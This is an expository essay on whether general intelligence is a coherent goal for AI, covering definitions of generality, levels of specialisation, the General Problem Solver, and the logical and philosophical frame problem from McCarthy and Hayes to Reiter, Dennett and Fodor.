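# Is general intelligence a coherent target for AI? Specialisation, the frame problem and general-purpose learning

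## What general and specialised mean for an AI system

AI researchers have long aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose competence extends well beyond one kind of task. Most AI systems, however, have been specialised, meaning that their builders fitted their design, training or use to a restricted set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein shapes. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a change in the rules of chess would have made Deep Blue useless until people reworked it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent.

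Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence makes sense as an aim for AI. Some hold that a workable intelligent system has to be specialised, and that what people call "general intelligence" is either impossible or not really general. Others reply that a general-purpose way of learning is both possible and useful, even if each system it produces is good at some things and poor at others. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of using the word "general" for several different properties.

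### Three senses of "general"

Universal generality is the most demanding sense: performing well in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter gave it a mathematical form. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward from what has gone before, which covers games of chance as well as fixed puzzles. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

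$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it gets a lot of reward in chess, which has a small weight, and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

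AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would satisfy universal generality if any agent could, since no agent can score higher. At each turn it considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI as defined because no program can compute K, and Legg and Hutter add that the planning would be infeasible even if a program could. Because the measure is an average, a high score implies good results in most simple environments but only reasonable results in many complex ones.

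A system has general learning capacity if it can in principle learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described generality in this sense in a December 2025 post quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He was answering LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who had said that general intelligence does not exist. Hassabis wrote that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense" (a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory). He counted both human brains and foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then put to many uses, as approximate Turing machines. In the same post he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

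Whether brains qualify as general is disputed, so an artificial example is clearer. A program could generate every possible program, share its running time among them, and stop when one passes a test for the task at hand. With unlimited time and memory, it would succeed at any task that some program can solve, provided that the test can recognise a solution. In practice it would be far too slow, since there are about 10³⁰ possible programs of just 100 bits. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) instead defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. An agent that meets this condition only in some domains has what the paper calls limited domain generality.

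Breadth is the weakest sense of "general" and probably the most common. A system has breadth if it can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of the tasks that people do or value. An educated adult has breadth almost by definition, because most definitions of this kind take people as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for writing about AGI, requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) credits Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising the term AGI among computer scientists in 2001, and lists their definition under human-level performance on cognitive tasks.

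Some people use more than one of these senses. Legg co-wrote the universal measure and is also, with Hassabis, one of the three directors behind the DeepMind Institute's essay. Hassabis had defended generality as a capacity to learn anything computable. Two months later, in February 2026, he told a summit in New Delhi that AGI would "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. There is nothing wrong with using both senses, but evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other.

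Breadth is a matter of degree and is always relative to some scope. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for a narrow range of conditions. They can still climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but they are helpless on the surface of Venus. He thinks human cognition follows the same pattern. He uses "generality" to mean the ability to handle entirely new tasks within the range of human experience, and adds that this is general only in a limited sense. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, and holds that any real system will learn some kinds of things much more efficiently than others.

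*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) measures an agent's breadth separately from its skill. It defines breadth as the entropy of the agent's degrees of success across contexts, after scaling them to add up to 1. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. With eight equally weighted contexts, an agent that succeeds equally in all of them has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0. The scaling removes the overall level of success, so an agent that is equally mediocre in all eight also has a breadth of 3 bits.

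A system can be general in one sense and not the other. The program that searches through all programs has general learning capacity but no usable breadth. A bundle of ten thousand fixed programs, one for each of ten thousand human tasks, would have breadth but could not learn. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they describe a system that can do tasks straight away or one that can learn to do them, and also by scope, which ranges from anything at all to the important part of what humans can do.

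### Four levels of specialisation

The meaning of "general" or "specialised" also depends on which part of a system it describes. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the system in response to data. The architecture is the fixed structure within which those changes happen, such as the arrangement of units and the connections between them in a neural network. Running the algorithm on particular data produces a trained model. The deployed system is that model plus the instructions, tools and permissions its operators give it. Builders can specialise any of these and leave the others general.

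Gradient descent, the method behind most current neural networks, is a general learning algorithm. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's numerical settings would affect a measured error, shifts every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Nothing in the procedure is specific to chess, proteins or language. Engineers have used it to produce a chess player, a protein model and a chatbot by changing the data, the error measure and often the architecture. Goldfeder and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, had task-specific training and a partly task-specific architecture. AlphaFold is therefore a specialised system, although its learning algorithm is general.

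A chatbot's developers train its model on text about nearly everything, so the model is broad. A bank can deploy that model with instructions to answer only questions about accounts, and with access only to account records. The bank's assistant is then a specialised system, even though the model inside it could do many other tasks.

The methods behind game-playing programs have become more general, while the trained programs have stayed narrow. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) arranges these methods from specific to general. Deep Blue combined a search through possible moves with a function that scored positions, and programs of this type depend on knowledge of the particular game. Later programs learn useful features from examples, and some generate their own examples through self-play. These methods now carry over to many domains, but a network that has learned only Go can still play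 only Go.

Chollet similarly distinguishes the process of acquiring skills from the skills it produces. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence that they can learn other things. This inference fails for Deep Blue because the general ability that went into it belonged to its programmers.

The levels are not perfectly distinct. Some large models contain many sub-networks and send each piece of input through only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as internal specialisation in a system that looks general from outside. They also separate knowledge of a domain from focus on it: engineers may need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein model, but the model may still benefit from training only on proteins.

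### States, actions, plans and policies

Arguments about the drawbacks of generality often rely on counting situations and choices, and a simple example can define the terms. A robot works in a kitchen and a study, and there is one cup, which is in the kitchen, the study or the robot's gripper. A state is a description of everything in the situation that matters to the task. Here it consists of the robot's room and the cup's location, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 states.

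An action is something the robot can do. This robot has four: go to the kitchen, go to the study, pick up, and put down. A state-action pair is one state together with one action, and the state-action space is the set of all such pairs. Here it has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, of which only 10 change anything. Going to the other room works in all six states, picking up works in the two states where the robot and the loose cup share a room, and putting down works in the two states where the robot holds the cup. The other 14 pairs, such as picking up in the kitchen when the cup is in the study, leave everything as it was. Adding rooms and objects multiplies these numbers quickly.

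Suppose that the goal is to have the cup in the study, and that the robot and the cup both start in the kitchen. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal: pick up, go to the study, put down. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, wherever the robot happens to be. One policy for the same goal is this:

| Robot | Cup | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
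| kitchen | kitchen | pick up | cup in gripper |
| kitchen | gripper | go to the study | robot in study, holding cup |
| study | gripper | put down | cup in study |
| study | kitchen | go to the kitchen | robot in kitchen with cup |
| kitchen | study | put down | no change, goal already met |
| study | study | put down | no change, goal already met |

A policy lets a robot recover from errors that it would miss if it blindly followed a plan. If the cup slips from the gripper at the first step, a robot blindly following the plan still drives to the study and carries out the put-down step with an empty gripper. A robot following the policy is back in the state where it and the cup are both in the kitchen, so it picks the cup up again. But a policy must cover all six states, and there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to assign one action to each.

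Legg and Hutter's agent is a policy in a wider sense. It takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions as input, while the robot needs only the present state. The agent may also give probabilities for several actions instead of choosing one. A specialised system needs a good policy only for a limited collection of states, actions and goals, while a universally general system would need one for every collection that a program can describe.

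### What makes a target coherent

Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue against AGI as a goal, propose that a definition should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. These three tests are useful even to readers who reject the paper's conclusion, but each can be interpreted more or less strictly.

A target is feasible if it can be reached, which may mean in principle or with finite time, memory and energy. AIXI is infeasible in both senses. The program that searches through all programs is feasible in principle for tasks with a usable test, but not with finite resources. Human breadth exists in humans, but its existence doesn't show how hard it is to build.

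A definition is consistent in the strict sense if all its conditions can hold together. Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition that claims to be general to describe something that is general in a meaningful way. Chollet's human-centred generality is consistent in the strict sense because he states its scope openly, but someone who thinks that "general" should mean unrestricted will object to the name.

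A target is assessable if researchers can measure progress towards it. *A Definition of AGI* measures breadth by adapting human psychological tests in ten cognitive domains, and in 2025 it gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a taxonomy of abilities as a first step. Chollet worries that developers who know the tasks in advance can get a high score through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so he wants tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

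Legg and Hutter concede that nobody can compute their measure exactly, but they deny that this counts against it as a definition. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. If mathematicians had defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. On this view, the definition should stay the same while the tests improve. To tell whether this year's system is closer to the goal than last year's, a researcher will want at least an approximation that can be run.

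For definitions based on learning, Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring adaptation speed, or how quickly a system acquires a new skill. The amount of data it needs and what it had already learned also matter. A program that learns a new card game in ten minutes after practising a thousand similar games has shown less ability to adapt than one that learns it as quickly after practising none.

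## General problem solvers and the frame problem in logic, 1957 to 1991

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. It would use one method for reaching goals, and a person would supply everything specific to a particular problem in a separate description. The same program could then prove theorems or solve puzzles with only the description changed.

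### Means-ends analysis

GPS used means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action's preconditions do not hold yet, the program makes meeting them a new goal and applies the same method.

The robot with a kitchen, a study and one cup can serve as a small puzzle. Suppose that the robot starts in the study, the cup is in the kitchen, and the goal is to have the cup in the study. Means-ends analysis then goes like this:

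1. The cup is in the wrong room. Putting it down in the study would remove this difference, but the robot must first be in the study with the cup in its gripper. The program makes this a subgoal.
2. The robot is not holding the cup. Picking it up would help, but the robot must first be in the same room as the cup. This becomes another subgoal.
3. The robot is in the wrong room for picking up the cup. Going to the kitchen removes the difference and has no preconditions, so the program applies it.
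4. The robot can now pick up the cup, which completes the subgoal from step 2.
5. The program returns to putting the cup down and finds that the robot is no longer in the study. Going to the study fixes this, and the robot puts the cup down.

The plan has four actions. A blind search might try most of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of four actions, while means-ends analysis considers an action only if it reduces a difference. But the order in which it tackles differences matters. If it had started with the robot's room, it would have found the robot already in the study, as required, and then had to move the robot out to fetch the cup. GPS avoided such mistakes by working on harder differences first, but a person had to specify which ones were harder.

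Newell and George Ernst later distinguished a problem solver's generality, which depends on the range of problems it can translate into its internal notation, from its power, which is its success in solving them once translated. Their book *GPS* (1969), a revision of a 1966 thesis, reports an attempt to widen that range. They tried the program on eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration and parsing sentences. But the examples were small, and for each kind a person had to work out the objects, the actions, the differences and their order of difficulty. Ernst and Newell also found that increasing generality could reduce power, because a richer notation can express more kinds of problem but makes it harder for a fixed method to detect differences and match actions to them.

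In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes came to a similar view from outside the project, writing that GPS's notation was so awkward for some problems that the program could solve only small examples. McCarthy later added that most of the knowledge people need for solving problems does not fit into rules for turning one expression into another. He still credited GPS as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from the subject matter. GPS's record is good evidence against the idea that one simple notation would suit every problem, but weaker evidence against general methods, because GPS could not learn and people had to supply everything it knew about a problem.

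### The case for domain knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued from his own work that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its domain, and much less from the generality of its reasoning method. In 1965 he and his colleagues began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Most chemical formulas have too many possible structures for a general search to check. DENDRAL ruled out most of them using what chemists knew about how molecules form and break apart.

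This became the guiding principle of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules. MYCIN, for example, had rules for using symptoms and laboratory tests to infer which bacterium was making a patient ill. Expert systems were specialised, but the part of the program that applied the rules was general, so engineers could reuse it with a different set of rules. Companies sold such programs without any rules as expert-system "shells".

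McCarthy thought that this kind of generality was too shallow. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote in 1986 as a postscript to an unpublished 1971 lecture, he pointed out that MYCIN could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. His other example was a definition that counts a sealed container as sterile if every bacterium inside is dead. A typical rule-based program could apply this definition only to bacteria it had individual names for, so it could not work out that heating a sealed container would kill all the bacteria inside. MYCIN did not need such knowledge to choose between bacteria. Feigenbaum's principle may therefore be a good guide to building a useful system for one domain, but McCarthy's examples show that little of such a system carries over to another.

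### McCarthy's diagnosis

McCarthy's draft for the lecture, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), described the goal as a general AI that can tackle any problem a human can, which is much more than a reusable rule engine. Fifteen years later he considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

McCarthy described two symptoms. First, a small addition to what a program was meant to do often meant rewriting it completely, starting with the way it stored data. Second, nobody knew how to make a database of common sense that any program could consult, with facts about moving objects, families, or buying and selling. He thought the key problem was finding a language for such a database.

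His candidate was logic, because a fact can be written as a logical sentence without specifying how a program will use it. For example, a program that knows two objects make a noise when they collide could use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise it has heard, or infer from silence that two cars did not crash. A rule such as "to make a noise, bang two objects together" has only the first of these uses.

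McCarthy expected facts about the effects of actions to be especially prominent in the database. He and Patrick Hayes had struggled with such facts in 1969.

### The logical frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus to state facts about actions. A situation is the state of the world at an instant, and result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone does action a in situation s. A fluent is a property whose value can differ between situations. A program finds a plan by proving that some sequence of actions leads to a situation where the goal holds.

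McCarthy and Hayes came upon the frame problem in an example about a phone call. A person looks up a number in the phone book, dials it, and talks to someone who is at home. When McCarthy and Hayes wrote down what each action does, they could not prove that the plan works. Their axioms did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They had to add these facts by hand.

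The logical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two formulas, one for painting and one for moving:

- After Paint(x, c), it is true that Colour(x, c).
- After Move(x, p), it is true that Position(x, p).

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the formulas only imply that it is in the garden. They are compatible with a world in which moving an object changes its colour, so A could have turned green on the way. The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action does not do:

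- If Colour(x, c) is true before Move(x, p), it is still true afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) is true before Paint(x, c), it is still true afterwards.

It now follows, correctly, that A is in the garden and still blue after the move. If there are other objects, the designer also needs axioms stating that painting A does not recolour B and that moving A does not move B. McCarthy's own version has four frame axioms for two actions, painting and moving blocks.

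With few actions and properties this is only a nuisance. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m fluents may require mn such conditions. Consider a domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes 3 properties. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an action and a property. In 100 × 3 = 300 of these pairs the action changes the property. The designer needs a frame axiom for each of the others:

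$$100 \times 1{,}000 - 100 \times 3 = 99{,}700$$

A specialised program with 5 actions and 10 properties would need at most 50 frame axioms, which an engineer could write in an afternoon. The problem is worse for a general database because people keep adding to it. If the database has 100 actions, adding one property that none of them affects requires another 100 frame axioms. McCarthy concluded that if the lists of actions and properties can grow, the description of an action is never finished.

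### Add lists and delete lists

Around 1969 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS, a planning system for an experimental robot. It combined logical proof with a search like that of GPS, and it dealt with change outside logic altogether. STRIPS keeps a list of sentences that are true now. Each action has a list of preconditions, a delete list of sentences that stop being true, and an add list of sentences that become true. To move A from the house to the garden, the program works as follows:

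- Precondition: Position(A, House).
- Delete: Position(A, House).
- Add: Position(A, Garden).

The program removes the sentence marked for deletion from its list, inserts the one marked for addition, and leaves the rest alone. A stays blue because the program has not changed the sentence about its colour. In the larger domain, 100 actions with 3 changes each need at most 300 deletions and 300 additions, and no frame axioms. Later researchers studied how hard it is to find plans in this notation, which is a separate question from how long the descriptions are.

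STRIPS was practical, but McCarthy objected that it was much more specialised than the full situation calculus. Designers had to choose the sentences on the list with care. For example, if the list also contains "A is indoors", moving A to the garden deletes its old position, but unless the designer has specified that "A is indoors" should be deleted too, the list will place A both in the garden and indoors. STRIPS could reason logically about a single situation, but its designers had to make sure that moving from one situation to the next did not introduce contradictions.

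### Default reasoning and circumscription

Other researchers wanted to keep describing change in logic, using a single rule of thumb that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. This rule is called the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program has used the law to conclude that A was still blue after being moved, and then learns that the move dropped A into a pot of red paint. The program should withdraw its conclusion, but in classical logic the old proof would still be valid.

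Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can defeat earlier conclusions. *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) listed such a default for the frame problem among the kinds of default reasoning in AI. McCarthy proposed circumscription, in which the designer writes a general rule that allows exceptions, such as that an object's location stays the same after an action unless the case is abnormal in this respect. The designer then lists the known abnormal cases, for instance that moving an object is abnormal with respect to that object's location.

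Circumscription adds the assumption that there are no more abnormal cases than the facts require. Among the possible worlds consistent with the axioms, it rules out any that has all the abnormal cases of another and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is true in every remaining world. Painting is not listed as an exception for location, so the painted object stays where it is in all of them.

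In the domain of 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the designer writes 1,000 rules of inertia, one per property, and 300 exceptions, one for each change. Anyone who later thinks of the paint pot can add an exception without changing the existing axioms, which is what McCarthy wanted from a common-sense database.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tested whether nonmonotonic logics gave the right answers. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), they reported that the conclusions were much weaker than the ones they had intended when they wrote the axioms. Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem.

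Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, and waiting has no specified effects. By inertia, Fred stays alive and the gun stays loaded unless something abnormal happens.

In the intended outcome, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. After the loading, the only exception to inertia is that Fred stops being alive when the gun is fired. This exception is unavoidable if the gun is loaded at that moment.

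The axioms are also all satisfied by an outcome in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. Shooting it then has no effect on Fred, so he survives. This outcome also has only one exception to inertia after the loading, which is that the gun does not stay loaded.

| | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive |
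| After waiting | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Exception to inertia | Fred's life ends at the shot | gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

Circumscription keeps both outcomes because neither set of exceptions is contained in the other. Fred is dead in one outcome and alive in the other, so the program can infer only that either he died or the gun became unloaded while nobody was touching it. A person rejects the unintended outcome because nothing happened that could have unloaded the gun, but the logic only compares sets of exceptions and takes no account of causes.

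Hanks and McDermott found that the difficulty did not depend on which of these logics they used or on how they represented time. One repair is to prefer outcomes in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, because the gun stays loaded until the shot. But if someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the same preference implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment. The example showed that a general preference for less change, which sounds like common sense, needs some account of what causes change.

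### Successor-state axioms

Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist in Toronto, offered a solution that stays within classical logic. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991), he organised the axioms by property instead of by action. The designer takes one property F and collects every way in which an action can make it true into a condition γ⁺. Every way in which an action can make it false goes into a condition γ⁻. The designer then assumes that these lists are complete. This gives a successor-state axiom:

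$$F(\text{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big)$$

In words, F is true after action a if and only if either a made it true, or it was already true and a did not make it false. The axiom covers both effects and non-effects. In the example, only painting changes an object's colour, so x has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting x with c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting x some other colour. A is therefore still blue after being moved to the garden, because moving is not painting.

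The same form settles the Yale shooting problem. Suppose a loaded gun becomes unloaded only when someone unloads or fires it. The axiom for the gun is that it is loaded after an action if someone has just loaded it, or if it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor shooting. Waiting is neither, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired. The axiom for Fred is that he is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun, so he dies. The unintended outcome contradicts the axiom for the gun, so there is no need to compare exceptions.

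Reiter's method uses one successor-state axiom for each property, so the domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs 1,000 of them instead of 99,700 frame axioms. It also uses one axiom for each action to state when the action is possible, which adds another 100. A new property that no existing action affects requires one more axiom, where the old approach required 100. However, the method is less flexible than circumscription. To allow for the pot of paint, the designer has to change the axiom for colour, because classical logic does not let a later sentence override it.

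Short descriptions do not guarantee fast reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguished the representational side of the frame problem from the inferential side. Successor-state axioms solve only the first. To compute the complete state of the world after ten actions, a program has to apply 1,000 axioms ten times, although at most 30 changes have occurred. The fluent calculus, which Thielscher developed further, instead represents the whole state as one expression. An action removes some parts of the expression and adds others, much as in STRIPS, and the rest carries over without separate inference.

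Reiter's paper also covers goal regression, which avoids some of this work by reasoning backwards from a question. To find out whether A is blue at the end, the program applies the colour axiom to the move, and the question becomes whether A was blue before the move. The preceding action was painting A blue, so the answer is yes. The program uses one axiom twice and can ignore the other 999 because the question already specifies which property matters.

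### Ramifications and qualifications

Reiter's subtitle calls his solution "simple" but adds "(sometimes)". One reason for caution is the ramification problem, which is how to state an action's indirect effects without listing them separately for every case. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too, although the action was only to move the cup. A successor-state axiom for position can allow for this if the designer specifies in it that moving a container also moves its contents. But if there is sugar on the spoon, or the cup is on a tray, the designer needs more conditions or a general account of how objects carry one another.

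The qualification problem is how to state when an action will succeed without listing everything that could prevent it. McCarthy and Hayes illustrated it with their phone call example. The page with the number may be missing from the book, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the entry, or the phone system may be out of order. They listed seven obstacles and observed that one can always think of more. McCarthy later used the rule that birds can fly, which fails for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet in concrete.

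Circumscription suits this problem well because the designer can write that a call succeeds unless something is abnormal, then add obstacles as they come to mind. Reiter's axioms for when an action is possible instead treat the designer's list of conditions as complete. A program that uses them may treat a call as certain to go through because the designer left power cuts off the list.

### What the solution presupposes

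The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. Logicians now have several ways to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged and still derive the intended conclusions. They have also extended these methods well beyond Reiter's original setting, which was necessary because a basic version of the situation calculus leaves out a lot. Brachman and Levesque (2005) listed omissions including how long actions take, hidden events, two actions at once, and continuous change such as pushing an object across a room. Filling these gaps doesn't require going back to 99,700 frame axioms, which result from one particular way of writing things down. The logical frame problem is therefore a poor argument that general intelligence is impossible.

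But the solutions all start from a list of properties that a designer has already chosen, and the savings depend on that choice. In the example, each action changes 3 properties out of 1,000. If the designer had instead recorded every object's distance from A, moving A would change a fact about almost every object, and inertia would be a bad default for those facts. According to the encyclopedia, the common-sense law of inertia is justified only with the right choice of objects and predicates. The example of the robot with the cup also depends on the designer's choice. It has only six states because its description leaves out the cup's temperature, the time of day and everything else irrelevant to the task.

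For a system with a fixed job, a person can choose once which properties to describe. A system meant for many kinds of task would face some that its designers had not foreseen, and different properties would matter in each. It could use logic to work out what follows from a description, but it would still have to find out what belongs in the description. Philosophers came to call this wider difficulty the frame problem.

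## The frame problem as a question of relevance, 1978 to 2013

Philosophers took up the frame problem in the late 1970s and turned it into a question about thinking in general. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. In 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has begun to act. Both questions are versions of the relevance problem, which is how a reasoner finds what bears on its task without examining everything it knows. Neither depends on logical notation or frame axioms.

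Specialised systems mostly avoid this problem, because their designers can decide in advance what is relevant. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore concluded that a workable mind or machine must consist of specialised parts.

### Dennett's robots

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this fact in its memory but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when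 its bomb goes off.

Dennett's third robot fails because it has to derive an implication and examine it before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on why logic makes this worse. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding axioms about relevance does not stop a program from deriving useless theorems, and the program can also derive theorems about how useless they are. Dennett thought a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

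Better knowledge would not have saved the second robot. Dennett supposes that it knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Even with all the right beliefs, it would still have to find the one about the bomb before time ran out. Dennett therefore distinguishes the relevance problem from the problem of induction, which asks what a thinker's evidence justifies it in believing about things it has not observed.

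Minsky and Roger Schank had proposed giving programs a stock of stereotyped situations. A program with a stereotype for restaurants, for example, would process details about menus and bills and use default assumptions for the rest. Dennett granted that such programs did well as long as events fitted the stereotypes or variations the designers had foreseen. Otherwise the programs recovered badly, and a person had to add something for each new case. In effect, the designers had solved the relevance problem themselves, and only for the situations they had thought of.

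McCarthy responded in his notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem in logic, which he considered essentially solved, and to call the wider one the "prediction problem", Drew McDermott's term. According to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), McDermott and Hayes also protested that the philosophers' issues were unrelated to the original problem. They had a point about the name, but the solutions in logic leave the philosophers' question open, because a robot that can state the effects of its actions briefly may still be unable to tell which effects to think about.

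McCarthy agreed with almost everything else in Dennett's essay. He added that knowledge is useless without a mechanism to apply it, and that the mechanisms in existing programs worked only because people had debugged the particular set of facts they used. Adding more true facts might lead a program that had drawn only true conclusions to draw false ones, a problem AI researchers called brittleness. McCarthy wrote that programs achieved their performance in limited domains "at the price of specialization", and that even their builders found the specialisation excessive. He blamed the expert-system technology of the time, which suggests that he did not think intelligence had to be narrow.

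### Anything may bear on anything

Fodor gave the relevance problem a more general form. He divided the mind into central processes, which fix beliefs and make plans, and peripheral systems, such as early vision and sentence parsing, which he considered modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features he associated with modules, including speed and a restricted domain, but encapsulation matters most here. An encapsulated process can draw on only a fixed, limited store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after a person measures them, so the visual process evidently has no access to the measurement.

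Fodor held that central processes are different because no one can tell in advance what may bear on a belief. Even the price of copper can bear on whether tonight's train will be late, if high prices have led thieves to steal cable from beside the track. Fodor compared everyday belief with science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. His purest case was reasoning by analogy, which depends on carrying information between subjects that nobody had thought were connected.

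Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that rules for relevance lead to an infinite regress. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that looks for eyes in a picture. To interpret two dots as eyes, the program must first recognise a face. To recognise the face, it must treat shape and hair as relevant and disregard shadows, which requires a broader context, such as a domestic scene where faces are likely. But it must also recognise the domestic scene by its relevant features. Wheeler points out that stored rules of thumb have the same problem, because the system needs another rule to decide which one applies.

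The regress shows that a system cannot choose every context by applying a rule chosen in some broader context, but it leaves open that the system gets some contexts in another way. In the same notes of 1985, McCarthy discussed a story in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to justify a step of logic, then to justify the justification. McCarthy thought Achilles should have said at the start that he takes the step because of how he is built. A program's first response to a picture could likewise come from its design or its training. Someone would still have to explain how a system gets first responses that are usually appropriate.

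### The argument for specialisation

These considerations suggest an argument that minds and useful machines have to be specialised:

1. If a process may draw on anything a system knows, its search for relevant information is intractable, meaning that it takes far too much time or memory.
2. Human thought is tractable, because people act in real time, and a useful machine must be tractable too.
3. Therefore, minds and useful machines consist of encapsulated processes.
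4. An encapsulated process can do well only at tasks for which its limited information is enough. Therefore, minds and useful machines consist of specialised processes.

The argument assumes that thinking is a form of computation. Fodor accepted that unrestricted search is intractable. His example was someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella, a decision far too small to justify searching everything the person believes. But he was also convinced that central thought is not encapsulated, so he gave up the assumption about computation, at least for central thought. In 2000 he wrote that it was "a mystery, not just a problem" what model of the mind cognitive science should try next. On this view people have general intelligence, but nobody knows how to explain it in computational terms, let alone program it.

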